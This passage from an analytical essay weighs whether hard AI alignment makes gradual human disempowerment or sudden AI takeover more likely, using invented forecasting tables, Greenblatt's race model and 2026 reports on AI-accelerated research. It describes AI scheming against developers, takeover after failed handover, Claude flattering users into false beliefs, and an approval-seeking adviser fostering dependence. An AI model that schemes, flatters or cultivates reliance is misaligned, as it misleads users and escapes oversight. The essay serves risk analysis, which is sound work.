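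Krueger expects the alignment tax to continue for a different reason. Even if developers know how to align AI, he expects that verifying whether a particular system is aligned will remain very expensive. An honest AI could offer to build a successor that has only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned but will beat the competition, and people might accept. A company that insisted on better evidence would face the expense of verification again with each new successor.

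Two recent mathematical models also describe burdens that don't end. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), human control can favour aligned AI while it lasts. Once that control ends, the AI population converges on whichever type grows best, if that type is present, whatever mix humans had established. To preserve alignment, people have to keep giving benefits specifically to aligned systems. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a single AI that has resources and cares too little about humans can push the human share down to a low level in finite time. But competition between AIs can raise the human share, because it affects the price of what humans supply. Both results hold only under the models' assumptions, and neither model shows how large the burden would be for real systems.

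Krueger has said that his real objection to Davidson is that he expects extreme trade-offs between safety and performance. Developers might find a way to align AI but not use it, because they would lose to competitors who skipped it. He therefore thinks alignment difficulty matters a great deal to gradual loss of control, even though he denies that solving alignment would prevent it. He considers the performance lost by aligning AI more important than the time it takes to work out how.

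### Resistance

Jedlička argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and his co-authors include only feedback loops that make things worse, though real societies also have feedback that slows change. He expects people to fight back, as English textile workers did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as farm labourers did when they attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. People have already gone on hunger strike against AI development and tried to poison its training data, and Hollywood writers went on strike for limits on its use. He points out that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than those earlier labourers.

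Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people it has displaced. The conflict could start well before AI can take over, because people would be reacting to a technological singularity they expect. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". He also doubts Kulveit and his co-authors' assumption that the loss of control would be global, because the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions and will probably adopt AI at different speeds.

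The objection is a fair criticism of stories in which nobody protests, but it doesn't show that protest would succeed. Jedlička himself notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and his co-authors describe a world in which employers no longer need human workers. They also expect AI-enhanced security forces to keep a revolt in check. Countries that resisted might also fall behind those that didn't, as Christiano expects. Resistance is most likely to matter early, while the economy still depends on human work.

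In the running example, the effect of alignment difficulty depends on whether people resist more when alignment is hard. Suppose resistance prevents a third of all cases of erosion, however hard alignment is. The probability of erosion after a slow takeoff then falls from 0.4 to about 0.27 if alignment is hard, and from 0.15 to 0.1 if it is easy. Going from 30 to 70 per cent confidence in "hard" raises the conditional danger by about 7 percentage points, from 15 to 22 per cent, compared with 10 points without resistance. But badly aligned AI may cause more scandals and so provoke more resistance. If resistance prevents half of the cases when alignment is hard and none when it is easy, the same change in confidence raises the conditional danger by only 2 points, from 16.5 to 18.5 per cent.

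### How much difficulty matters on each view

The table below expresses the main positions as probabilities that human control erodes after a slow takeoff. None of these people gave such numbers, which are invented to fit the arguments and leave out resistance. The last two columns show the forecaster's estimate at 30 and 70 per cent confidence that alignment is hard.

| View | Erosion if hard | Erosion if easy | "Hard" at 30% | "Hard" at 70% |
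|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Christiano:** AI pursues what people can measure instead of what they want | 0.40 | 0.05 | 15.5% | 29.5% |
| **Davidson:** erosion needs AI that stays mildly misaligned | 0.15 | 0.02 | 6% | 11% |
| **Greenblatt:** one payment of the tax may be enough, and failures mostly lead to takeover | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2% | 4% |
| **Krueger:** competition punishes anyone who keeps paying for safety | 0.70 | 0.40 | 49% | 61% |
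| **Kulveit:** institutions stop serving people even if AI does as it is told | 0.60 | 0.50 | 53% | 57% |

All five estimates rise after bad news about alignment, but the size of the rise has little to do with how worried each person is. Someone with Kulveit's view would already be very worried about erosion and would have little reason to worry more, since better alignment wouldn't have helped much. The same news would nearly double the estimate on both Christiano's view and Greenblatt's, but Greenblatt's starts so low that the increase would hardly matter.

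A forecaster's probability of gradual loss of control depends more on whose view they accept than on new evidence about how hard alignment is. A forecaster who stays 30 per cent confident that alignment is hard but switches from Greenblatt's view to Krueger's would go from 2 to 49 per cent. Much of that change depends on whether people who want to stay in charge have to make sacrifices once or for as long as they have competitors.

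## When easier alignment makes gradual loss of control more likely

On all five views in the table above, hard alignment makes erosion at least slightly more likely. But it can also make erosion less likely, because AI may take over before human control has had time to erode, or people may not trust AI enough to hand it their decisions. A forecaster who gives these effects enough weight should lower their estimate of how likely erosion is after bad news about alignment.

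### Takeover leaves fewer futures in which control can erode

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, and they lose immediately if they fail. In Phase 2, they have to keep control of the future even though AI outperforms them at essentially everything. He thinks gradual disempowerment is the baseline outcome for worlds that "make it out of Phase 1", because competition will push people to let AI act on its own.

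If alignment is harder, fewer futures reach Phase 2. Suppose human control erodes in 30 per cent of futures without a takeover. If the probability of takeover is 20 per cent, the probability of erosion is 0.8 × 0.3 = 24 per cent. If bad news about alignment raises the probability of takeover to 50 per cent, the probability of erosion falls to 0.5 × 0.3 = 15 per cent, but the total probability of disaster rises from 44 to 65 per cent.

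Only the overall probability of erosion falls, and it would not fall if hard alignment also raised the chance of erosion in the surviving worlds from 30 to 48 per cent.

The survival effect is large enough to reverse the result for some of the views in the previous section. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that takeover comes first in 30 per cent of slow takeoffs if alignment is hard and 5 per cent if it is easy, and that the invented figures for Kulveit's view (60 per cent if alignment is hard and 50 per cent if it is easy) apply only when no takeover comes first. The overall probability of erosion is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 if alignment is hard and 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 if it is easy. Raising the probability that alignment is hard from 30 to 70 per cent now lowers the estimate from about 46 to 44 per cent, instead of raising it from 53 to 57. With the figures for Christiano's view, the estimate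 still rises, from about 12 to 21 per cent, because he thinks alignment matters much more in worlds where no takeover comes first.

Only takeovers that follow a slow takeoff count here. If alignment looks harder but a forecaster becomes more worried only about fast takeoffs, their probability of erosion given a slow takeoff stays the same.

To prevent a gradual loss of control, a takeover also has to happen before the point of no return. Mowshowitz quotes Davidad, an AI safety researcher, who thought that economic competition or psychological manipulation might cause an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years, but that human extinction was ten to twenty years away. On that timetable, a takeover in year twelve would come too late.

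### Reliable AI gets more decisions

People tend to delegate more to systems they trust. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a classic model in which people are more likely to rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. According to research cited in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), office workers who have more confidence in AI report putting less critical thought into their work.

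Programmers who use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, show a similar pattern. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that Anthropic analysed millions of interactions and found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without approving each action in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people with 750 sessions. Trust may not be the only reason, since The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* mentions that the product was improving and that experienced users might set more ambitious tasks. Experienced users were still supervising the agent, since they interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

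Delegation can erode human control even if every step is sensible. Suppose a ministry lets a reliable AI system decide benefit claims, then appeals, then the rules themselves. Each change saves money and reduces errors, but after fifteen years nobody at the ministry can judge whether the rules are fair. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this kind of process, in which reasonable choices together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions. It counts the result as permanent disempowerment only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. A high level of delegation isn't enough, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules.

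If alignment is hard, AI's mistakes may put people off before they reach that point. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that people sometimes rely on automation too much, but sometimes reject it after seeing it make errors. That reaction protects them only from errors they can see. People may trust a system that hides its failures as much as one that has none, so if alignment is hard, they could end up delegating just as extensively to much worse AI.

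### What 1.5 million conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* looked for signs that people were giving up their judgement to a chatbot in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, had helped write the original argument about gradual disempowerment, and the other two worked at Anthropic.

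One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of risk. In a comparison with human ratings, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human's. The rates of severe risk below come from Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, a summary of the study.

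| Risk | Example | Severe risk | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False beliefs about reality** | Claude confirms a user's theory that relatives are spying on them | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| **Moral judgements that aren't the user's own** | Claude declares a partner "toxic" and the user accepts this | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| **Actions that don't fit the user's values** | Claude writes a message to an ex-partner and the user sends it unchanged | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

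The last column also includes conversations with only moderate risk. It probably misses many cases, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. The rate of severe risk is low, but at 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of false beliefs. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 per cent) than in those about software (below 1 per cent).

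Users mostly asked for this kind of help, with questions like "what should I do?", and seldom pushed back. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their agency. In a separate sample of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when the risk was moderate or severe. They gave below-average ratings when they seemed to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often with regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs still tended to rate the conversations highly.

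Risky conversations also became more common in this second sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

These findings give the trust argument only limited support. Claude most often risked distorting people's beliefs by flattering them. This is an alignment failure, because Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced advice. Better alignment should therefore reduce the risk, although Anthropic doesn't expect less flattery to be enough, because users also treat Claude as an authority. The study also didn't test whether people delegate more to better-aligned models, so it can't show whether easier alignment makes the problem better or worse.

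The study's definition also leaves out much of what the trust argument is about. Deferring to AI doesn't count as disempowerment unless it distorts a person's beliefs, values or actions, and neither does losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars once there is GPS. A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a forum post about the study, asks how often chatbots give good advice that slowly weakens people's habit of deciding for themselves, and thinks this might describe most conversations. The study can't answer this, because it examined each conversation separately and didn't follow users over time.

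It provides even less evidence about society as a whole, because a week of private conversations with one company's chatbot can't show whether voters, shareholders and ministers are losing influence over their institutions. The paper describes gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural problem that could occur with or without the personal kind it measures.

### How reliance builds up

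Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a mathematical model of a person who consults an AI adviser repeatedly. Reliance is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes after each round:

new reliance = (1 − decay) × old reliance + growth × (1 − old reliance)

Suppose growth is 0.1 and decay is 0.02. Someone who starts with no reliance will follow the advice about 60 per cent of the time after ten rounds, and eventually about 83 per cent of the time. Oberman gives the example of a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the route alone.

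Oberman defines a person's power as what they could still secure if the adviser gave the worst possible advice. If the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done anyway, relying more on the adviser never increases this power and may reduce it. This is true even of a benevolent adviser, so the person may get better outcomes and still have less power. The result supports the trust argument, although losing a guarantee against bad advice does little harm if the adviser never gives any.

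The model also shows how poor alignment can increase reliance. An adviser that aims only for approval has a reason to make the person dependent if the relationship lasts long enough for the benefit to outweigh the effort. In one of Oberman's examples, the best strategy for such an adviser includes building reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds, but never in sessions of fifteen. The model leaves out people who use advice to make a plan of their own, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and chooses a different road.

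### Power concentration and faster deployment

Easy alignment could also help a few people gain power over everyone else. Mowshowitz points out that even dictators have needed people to work and fight for them, and have had to worry about rebellion. Obedient AI would remove both constraints, whereas misaligned AI soldiers might make the dictator their first victim.

This is power concentration, so a forecaster estimating only erosion should leave it out. But someone who wants the probability of *any* disaster after a slow takeoff should include it, and that probability could fall as alignment comes to look harder.

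Easier alignment may also bring powerful AI into use sooner. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that alignment work speeds up the commercial development of artificial superintelligence (ASI) because it makes AI more acceptable to customers and governments. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer. Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s to align AI. It made ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots, and ChatGPT's success helped start the race to build superintelligence.

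Nielsen is mainly worried that superintelligence will make it easy to create catastrophic weapons, whether or not humans control it. Gradual loss of control also requires companies and governments to adopt AI so quickly that courts and parliaments have no time to adapt. His argument is also about alignment *work*, which can make AI more marketable even if alignment as a whole is very hard. It supports a link between easy alignment and gradual loss of control only if easier alignment leads to quicker adoption.

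Byrnes objects that alignment is the right goal if one AI system ends up dominating the world. Nielsen replies in a postscript that alignment work has probably brought such a system closer in time but also made it less likely. If so, the work has made a world of many competing AI systems more likely, and Mowshowitz expects humans to lose control gradually in such a world.

Difficulty in aligning AI doesn't necessarily keep it off the market, however. Anthropic reports that newer models still flatter users, though less than before, and people use them anyway. Users even seem to reward some alignment failures by rating risky conversations highly. Companies could therefore deploy misaligned AI as quickly as aligned AI, at least until it caused damage that customers noticed.

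Aligned AI could also warn people that they were losing control. Mowshowitz, who expects human control to erode even with aligned AI, thinks that asking the AI how to prevent this "could work". He wouldn't want this to be the main plan, because people might take irreversible steps before they asked, such as making superintelligence available to everyone. Davidson is more optimistic in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand and respond to it, and that handing decisions to aligned AI might increase people's effective control, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. He also expects people to copy those who visibly flourish with AI and avoid the habits of those it exploits. The chatbot study gives some reason to doubt this, because most users who acted on false beliefs showed no sign of regret.

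### The running example with the sign reversed

Suppose the forecaster in the running example accepts the trust argument. They think people will hand over their most important decisions in 70 per cent of slow takeoffs if alignment is easy, but in only 50 per cent if it is hard, because people are more reluctant to rely on unreliable AI. In half of these cases, people can never take the decisions back. The probability of erosion given a slow takeoff is then 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 if alignment is easy and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if it is hard. The other assumptions stay the same.

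| | "Hard" at 30% | "Hard" at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional danger of a fast takeoff** | 25% | 45% |
| **Conditional danger of a slow takeoff** | 32% | 28% |
| **Joint probability of the fast scenario** | 10% | 18% |
| **Joint probability of the slow scenario** | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| **Every other outcome** | 70.8% | 65.2% |

As the forecaster becomes more confident that alignment is hard, their estimate for the fast scenario rises by 8 percentage points and their estimate for the slow one falls by only 2.4, so they become more pessimistic overall.

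This result assumes that people can take decisions back from misaligned AI as easily as from aligned AI. If they permanently fail to do so in 70 per cent of cases when alignment is hard, instead of half, the probability of erosion is 0.35 whether alignment is hard or easy, and learning which it is doesn't change that probability. At 80 per cent, hard alignment again makes erosion more likely (0.40 against 0.35). Whether people can take decisions back depends largely on when AI's failures come to light. A scandal in the second year might persuade a ministry to keep its human staff, but by the twelfth year there might be nobody left who could do the work.

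## Whether alignment difficulty and takeoff speed are linked

So far, the forecaster in the running example has given a fast takeoff a 40 per cent chance whether alignment is hard or easy. Research suggesting that alignment is hard then raises the forecaster's estimate of the danger from each kind of takeoff, but not the probability of either kind. If difficulty and speed are linked, the same research also changes the probability of a fast takeoff. As one kind of takeoff becomes more likely, the other becomes less likely, so either sudden takeover or gradual loss of control could become less likely overall, even though each kind of takeoff would be more dangerous if it happened. The critic's objection is strongest in this case.

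### Returns to research

People disagree even about the direction of the link. A useful exchange about it took place in September 2025 in the comments on Raemon's post *The title is reasonable* (2025), which defends the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

The forecaster Eli Lifland argued there that slow takeoffs and hard alignment should tend to go together. Takeoff speed depends partly on the returns to research, meaning how much progress each extra unit of research labour produces. If returns are low, adding AI systems to the research effort won't speed it up much, and takeoff will be slow. But whatever makes capabilities research unproductive probably makes alignment research unproductive too. Greenblatt, restating the argument, gave the example that theory and small experiments might not generalise well. A company that can't learn about large models from small ones has to run a full-sized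 experiment every time, whether it is testing a faster training method or a way to remove hidden goals.

Greenblatt mostly agreed, but he thinks alignment would be harder if intelligence has a small, simple core that somebody could discover largely from first principles. He doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that systems built after the discovery would differ so much from earlier ones that experience with the earlier ones would be of little use. Such a discovery could also make AI far more capable within months, so in this case a fast takeoff and hard alignment would occur together.

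In this exchange, "hard" means that alignment takes a lot of research labour, which is only one measure of difficulty. Another is the alignment tax, the performance companies lose by aligning their systems, and the low-returns argument wouldn't obviously apply to it.

Lifland also thought that the link he proposed should make forecasters more confident, whichever way they lean. If slow takeoff and hard alignment go together, the extra room for research partly offsets the extra research needed. In an invented example, suppose that a fast takeoff leaves room for 15 years' worth of alignment research and a slow one for 45, and that the two are equally likely. An optimist thinks alignment is equally likely to need 10 or 30 years' worth, and a pessimist thinks it is equally likely to need 20 or 60.

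| | Optimist's chance of finishing in time | Pessimist's chance |
|---|---|---|
| **No link** | 75% | 25% |
| **Slow takeoff always goes with hard alignment** | 100% | 0% |
| **Fast takeoff always goes with hard alignment** | 50% | 50% |

Lifland's link rules out both the fast takeoff with a hard alignment problem that worries the optimist and the slow takeoff with an easy one that the pessimist hopes for. The simple-core link instead brings their views closer together. Real links would be weaker than these, but even a weak link would shift their estimates in the same direction as the strong version.

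### Greenblatt's model of the race

Lifland was commenting on a rough model that Greenblatt had just posted. Greenblatt had said the book's argument might not apply if a million AI systems, all somewhat smarter than humans, each spent 100 years on alignment. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it very unlikely that anyone could get that much work out of AI without first pausing or slowing down. In reply, Greenblatt tried to estimate how much work people would get.

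He assumes that an AI company spends 5 per cent of its resources on preventing takeover, in addition to any alignment work that pays for itself commercially, and never slows down for long. The model depends on one milestone, the first AI capable enough for people to hand it all safety research.

The first half of the model is about whether people can align that AI. Greenblatt supposes it arrives in late 2030, five years after he wrote. He also assumes that AI barely speeds up safety research for the first three years, then makes it 2.5 times as fast for a year and four times as fast for another. That gives 3 + 2.5 + 4 = 9.5 years' worth of research in five calendar years. He thinks the milestone system has a 40 per cent chance of scheming against its developers by default, and that safety work would reduce this.

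| | Safety budget spent well | Spent as he expects companies to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| **The system schemes** | 15% | 25% |
| **It doesn't scheme, but the handover fails anyway** | 20% | 60% |
| **Overall chance of failure, as he gives it** | about 25% | about 70% |

A handover could fail without scheming if the system had poor judgement or the company never seriously tried to hand over the work. The figures are rough. The two risks in the first column combine to 32 per cent rather than 25, and Greenblatt later added that 60 per cent was too pessimistic but did not settle on a new figure.

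In the second half, the aligned system has to keep its successors aligned while the other 95 per cent of the company's resources go into making them more capable. Greenblatt crudely assumes that copies of the system will find a lasting solution if at least 100,000 of them can each do 20 years of research before AI becomes three standard deviations more capable. Otherwise, he assumes that AI takes over. He calls this rule somewhat more conservative than his actual view.

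If the copies stayed at 40 times human speed, 20 years of research would take half a calendar year. They would probably finish too late, because Greenblatt thinks there is about a 65 per cent chance that AI gains the three standard deviations in less time than that. But the researchers improve along the way. He guesses that systems one standard deviation better would be as useful as a threefold increase in speed, and systems two standard deviations better as useful as a tenfold increase. If the speed-up grows smoothly at that rate, it averages about 355 times human speed over the whole period, and the 20 years of work takes about three weeks, close to his own figure of 0.05 years. The copies then finish too late only if AI gains the three standard deviations in less than about three weeks, and he puts the chance that things turn out fine at perhaps 80 per cent.

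Multiplying Greenblatt's estimates for the two halves, which he doesn't do himself, gives a 24 per cent chance of success if companies spend the safety budget as he expects (0.3 × 0.8) and 60 per cent if they spend it well (0.75 × 0.8). He thinks the real situation is mostly more hopeful than the first half suggests, since people could also slow down or try other plans.

In this model, whether the safety researchers finish in time depends more on how much labour they need relative to the capability researchers than on how long takeoff lasts. They get one unit of labour for every 19 that go into capabilities. By Greenblatt's rule they need 100,000 × 20 = 2 million years of work, so they finish in time if the capability researchers need at least 38 million years of work to gain the three standard deviations. If low returns tripled both requirements, takeoff would be slower and alignment harder,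 but the outcome would be the same. For Greenblatt, the key question is therefore how the returns to safety research compare with the returns to capabilities research.

### Objections to the model

Habryka noticed that the new rule required a fiftieth as much work as the original claim, because it involved a tenth as many systems, each working for a fifth as long. He still disagreed with the estimates but found the smaller amount much less implausible. Greenblatt replied that a factor of 50 was within his margin of error, which means that the 80 per cent figure isn't very reliable. At the same average speed, 50 times as much work would take almost three years instead of three weeks, and the copies would then lose unless takeoff was slow.

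Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the 60 per cent estimate for the risk of a failed handover was far too high. He argued that by then capability research will also require good judgement about work that is hard to check. A company that can get such judgement from its AI for capability research should be able to get it for alignment research too, unless the AI is scheming, a risk Greenblatt had already counted separately.

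Greenblatt answered that capability research gets better feedback, because researchers can see whether a model scores higher, whereas a scheming model tries not to be caught. Shah accepted that capability research has better feedback at present, mainly because researchers can use existing systems, while much of alignment research depends on future ones. He expected the difference to shrink, and noted that many alignment methods can be advanced without studying an actual schemer.

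Their disagreement matters for Lifland's link. If Shah is right that alignment and capabilities research need nearly the same things, the returns to both should rise and fall together. If alignment research has worse feedback, AI could speed up capabilities research while alignment research lagged behind. A fast takeoff would then go with hard alignment even if intelligence had no simple core.

Soares rejected the premise that enough labour would solve alignment. He doubted that large amounts of "dumb labor" can add up to a solution, that finding a flaw in a system lets people fix it, or that humans could tell which research was on the right track. If he is right, neither 2 million nor 100 million years of work would guarantee a solution, and the returns to capability research are little evidence of how hard alignment is.

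### Counting speed twice

One apparent link between alignment difficulty and takeoff speed comes only from how "hard" is defined. If "hard" means "too hard to finish in the time available", then a faster takeoff makes alignment harder by definition, because it leaves less time. Suppose alignment takes three years of work. It would count as hard in a six-week takeoff and easy in a ten-year one, although the work is the same.

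The forecaster in the running example could easily make this mistake. They thought that a fast takeoff with hard alignment would end in takeover 60 per cent of the time, partly because people would have only weeks or months to make repairs. Now they reason that having so little time for repairs also makes alignment more likely to be hard, and they raise the probability of "hard" given a fast takeoff from 30 to 60 per cent. To keep the overall probability of "hard" at 30 per cent, they lower its probability given a slow takeoff to 10 per cent.

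| | Speed counted once | Speed counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional danger of a fast takeoff** | 25% | 40% |
| **Conditional danger of a slow takeoff** | 22.5% | 17.5% |

The forecaster has counted the shortage of time twice, once in setting the 60 per cent and again in deciding how often it applies. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal this error, because the probabilities still add up.

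The remedy is to measure difficulty without a deadline, so that time affects only how likely each danger is at a given difficulty. Greenblatt's model does this by treating the work required and the time AI takes to improve as separate inputs. The upper levels of Martin's scale of techniques don't, because they already assume a sudden jump in ability.

### The running example with a link

The arguments about returns to research and a simple core do describe real links, because each gives a reason why the amount of work would vary with takeoff speed. Two cases illustrate their effect. In the first, slow takeoff goes with hard alignment, so a fast takeoff has a 20 per cent chance if alignment is hard and a 60 per cent chance if it is easy. In the second, fast takeoff goes with hard alignment, and the chances are 70 per cent if alignment is hard and 10 per cent if it is easy. In both cases, a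 forecaster who is 50 per cent confident in "hard" would give a fast takeoff a 40 per cent chance, and the dangers in each cell stay the same as before. Each entry in the table shows the change as confidence in "hard" rises from 30 to 70 per cent.

| | No link | Slow goes with hard | Fast goes with hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability of a fast takeoff** | 40% throughout | 48% to 32% | 28% to 52% |
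| **Conditional danger of a fast takeoff** | 25% to 45% | 16.3% to 31.9% | 47.5% to 57.1% |
| **Conditional danger of a slow takeoff** | 22.5% to 32.5% | 26.5% to 35.6% | 18.1% to 25.9% |
| **Joint probability of the fast scenario** | 10% to 18% | 7.8% to 10.2% | 13.3% to 29.7% |
| **Joint probability of the slow scenario** | 13.5% to 19.5% | 13.8% to 24.2% | 13.05% to 12.45% |

If hard alignment tends to come with slow takeoff, learning that alignment is hard still makes both sudden takeover and gradual loss of control more likely, but it raises the probability of gradual loss of control far more. If hard alignment tends to come with fast takeoff, learning that alignment is hard more than doubles the probability of sudden takeover. Gradual loss of control becomes slightly less likely overall, because although a slow takeoff is now more dangerous, it is also much less likely to happen.

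The joint probability of a scenario rises with confidence in "hard" only if

P(takeoff | hard) × danger if hard > P(takeoff | easy) × danger if easy

where "takeoff" means the kind of takeoff that the scenario requires. After a fast takeoff, takeover is six times as likely if alignment is hard (0.6 against 0.1). The fast scenario therefore becomes less likely only if a fast takeoff is more than six times as likely when alignment is easy. Erosion after a slow takeoff is only about 2.7 times as likely if alignment is hard (0.4 against 0.15), so a weaker link is enough to reverse the result. In the last column a slow takeoff is three times as likely when alignment is easy (0.9 against 0.3), which just passes that threshold.

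As long as hard alignment makes both fast and slow takeoffs more dangerous, a link between alignment difficulty and takeoff speed can't make both sudden takeover and gradual loss of control less likely when alignment is hard, because a fall in the probability of one kind of takeoff raises the probability of the other. In this example, hard alignment also raises the total probability of the two disasters whatever the link, because even the less dangerous kind of takeoff has a 0.4 chance of disaster when alignment is hard, well above the 0.15 chance for the more dangerous kind when alignment is easy.

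The conditional dangers rise in every column, for a reason that doesn't depend on these particular numbers. By Bayes' rule,

odds of hard, given fast = odds of hard × P(fast | hard) / P(fast | easy)

The research multiplies the forecaster's odds that alignment is hard by about 5.4. If it provides no other evidence about takeoff speed, the last fraction stays the same, so the odds that alignment is hard given a fast takeoff also rise by a factor of about 5.4, as do the odds given a slow takeoff. The only exceptions are extreme links between difficulty and speed. For instance, if a fast takeoff were impossible when alignment is hard, the danger given a fast takeoff would stay at 10 per cent regardless of the research.

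A forecaster who finds both arguments equally convincing can average the two links, which gives a fast takeoff a 45 per cent chance if alignment is hard and 35 per cent if it is easy. The probability of the fast scenario then rises from 10.6 to 20 per cent and that of the slow one from 13.4 to 18.3 per cent, close to the figures with no link. So treating difficulty and speed as independent is an acceptable approximation for someone who doesn't know whether hard alignment makes a fast takeoff more or less likely, but not for someone confident that intelligence has a simple core.

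### How fast AI was advancing in late 2026

Recent evidence about takeoff speed affects the probability of a fast takeoff. If takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are linked, it also affects the probability that alignment is hard.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80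 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A separate METR analysis, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), evaluated publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research. It also found rapid progress, and reported that these abilities were getting harder to measure as they improved.

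Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study. Her reasoning goes as follows:

1. AI capabilities depend on both training compute and better algorithms. Since compute isn't growing any faster than before, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times allowing for uncertainty.
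2. Better algorithms come from both labour and experiments. If these matter about equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra stresses that her figure is very uncertain, but even a much lower one would be well ahead of Greenblatt's example, where research labour reached three times its normal speed only in late 2028. The slow first half of his model, which lasts three years, may have taken closer to one year. That would leave less calendar time for alignment research, but safety researchers might still get as much done if AI helps them equally.

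Progress that is already fast doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) assesses two conclusions that people drew from the Anthropic study. He thinks the study is strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. That acceleration would require a feedback loop in which more capable AI provides more research labour, the extra labour increases total research effort, and the extra effort makes AI more capable still. To Davidson, the first step now looks much stronger than he had believed, and the third a little stronger. He raised his estimate of the second only slightly, because a shortage of computing for experiments hasn't held progress back so far but could do so later. He concludes that whether progress will keep accelerating "still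 could go either way". In the running example, this would be a reason to put the chance of a fast takeoff somewhat above 40 per cent, but not close to certainty.

Evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, although AI was automating parts of the work. On 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's contribution to building its own successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI could be a major factor in progress without having made it much faster overall, or the lab may have sped up between October and November. The formal assessment deserves more weight than an interview remark, but it describes an earlier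 period.

These findings also bear on whether a faster takeoff would go with easier or harder alignment. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. By Lifland's argument, high returns to capability research suggest that alignment research will be productive too. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers, and may not extend to work that is harder to check. Much alignment research is hard to check. If AI speeds up only easily checked work, capabilities could advance quickly while alignment research falls behind, as Greenblatt feared in his exchange with Shah.

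Whether evidence of a fast takeoff should raise or lower confidence that alignment is hard depends on the direction of the link. Suppose the forecaster, still 30 per cent confident that alignment is hard, sees evidence that raises the probability of a fast takeoff by 20 percentage points and bears on difficulty only through speed. Their confidence that alignment is hard falls to about 23 per cent if hard alignment is correlated with slow takeoff, as in the table above, and rises to 42.5 per cent if it is correlated with fast takeoff.

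## What forecasters' numbers show about a shared cause

If alignment difficulty is a shared cause of sudden takeover and gradual loss of control, forecasters who think alignment is harder should tend to give higher estimates of both. Testing this requires asking each forecaster how hard they think alignment is, how likely takeover is after a fast takeoff, and how likely gradual loss of control is after a slow one. Most existing surveys collect only some of these answers.

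### Shares of a catastrophe

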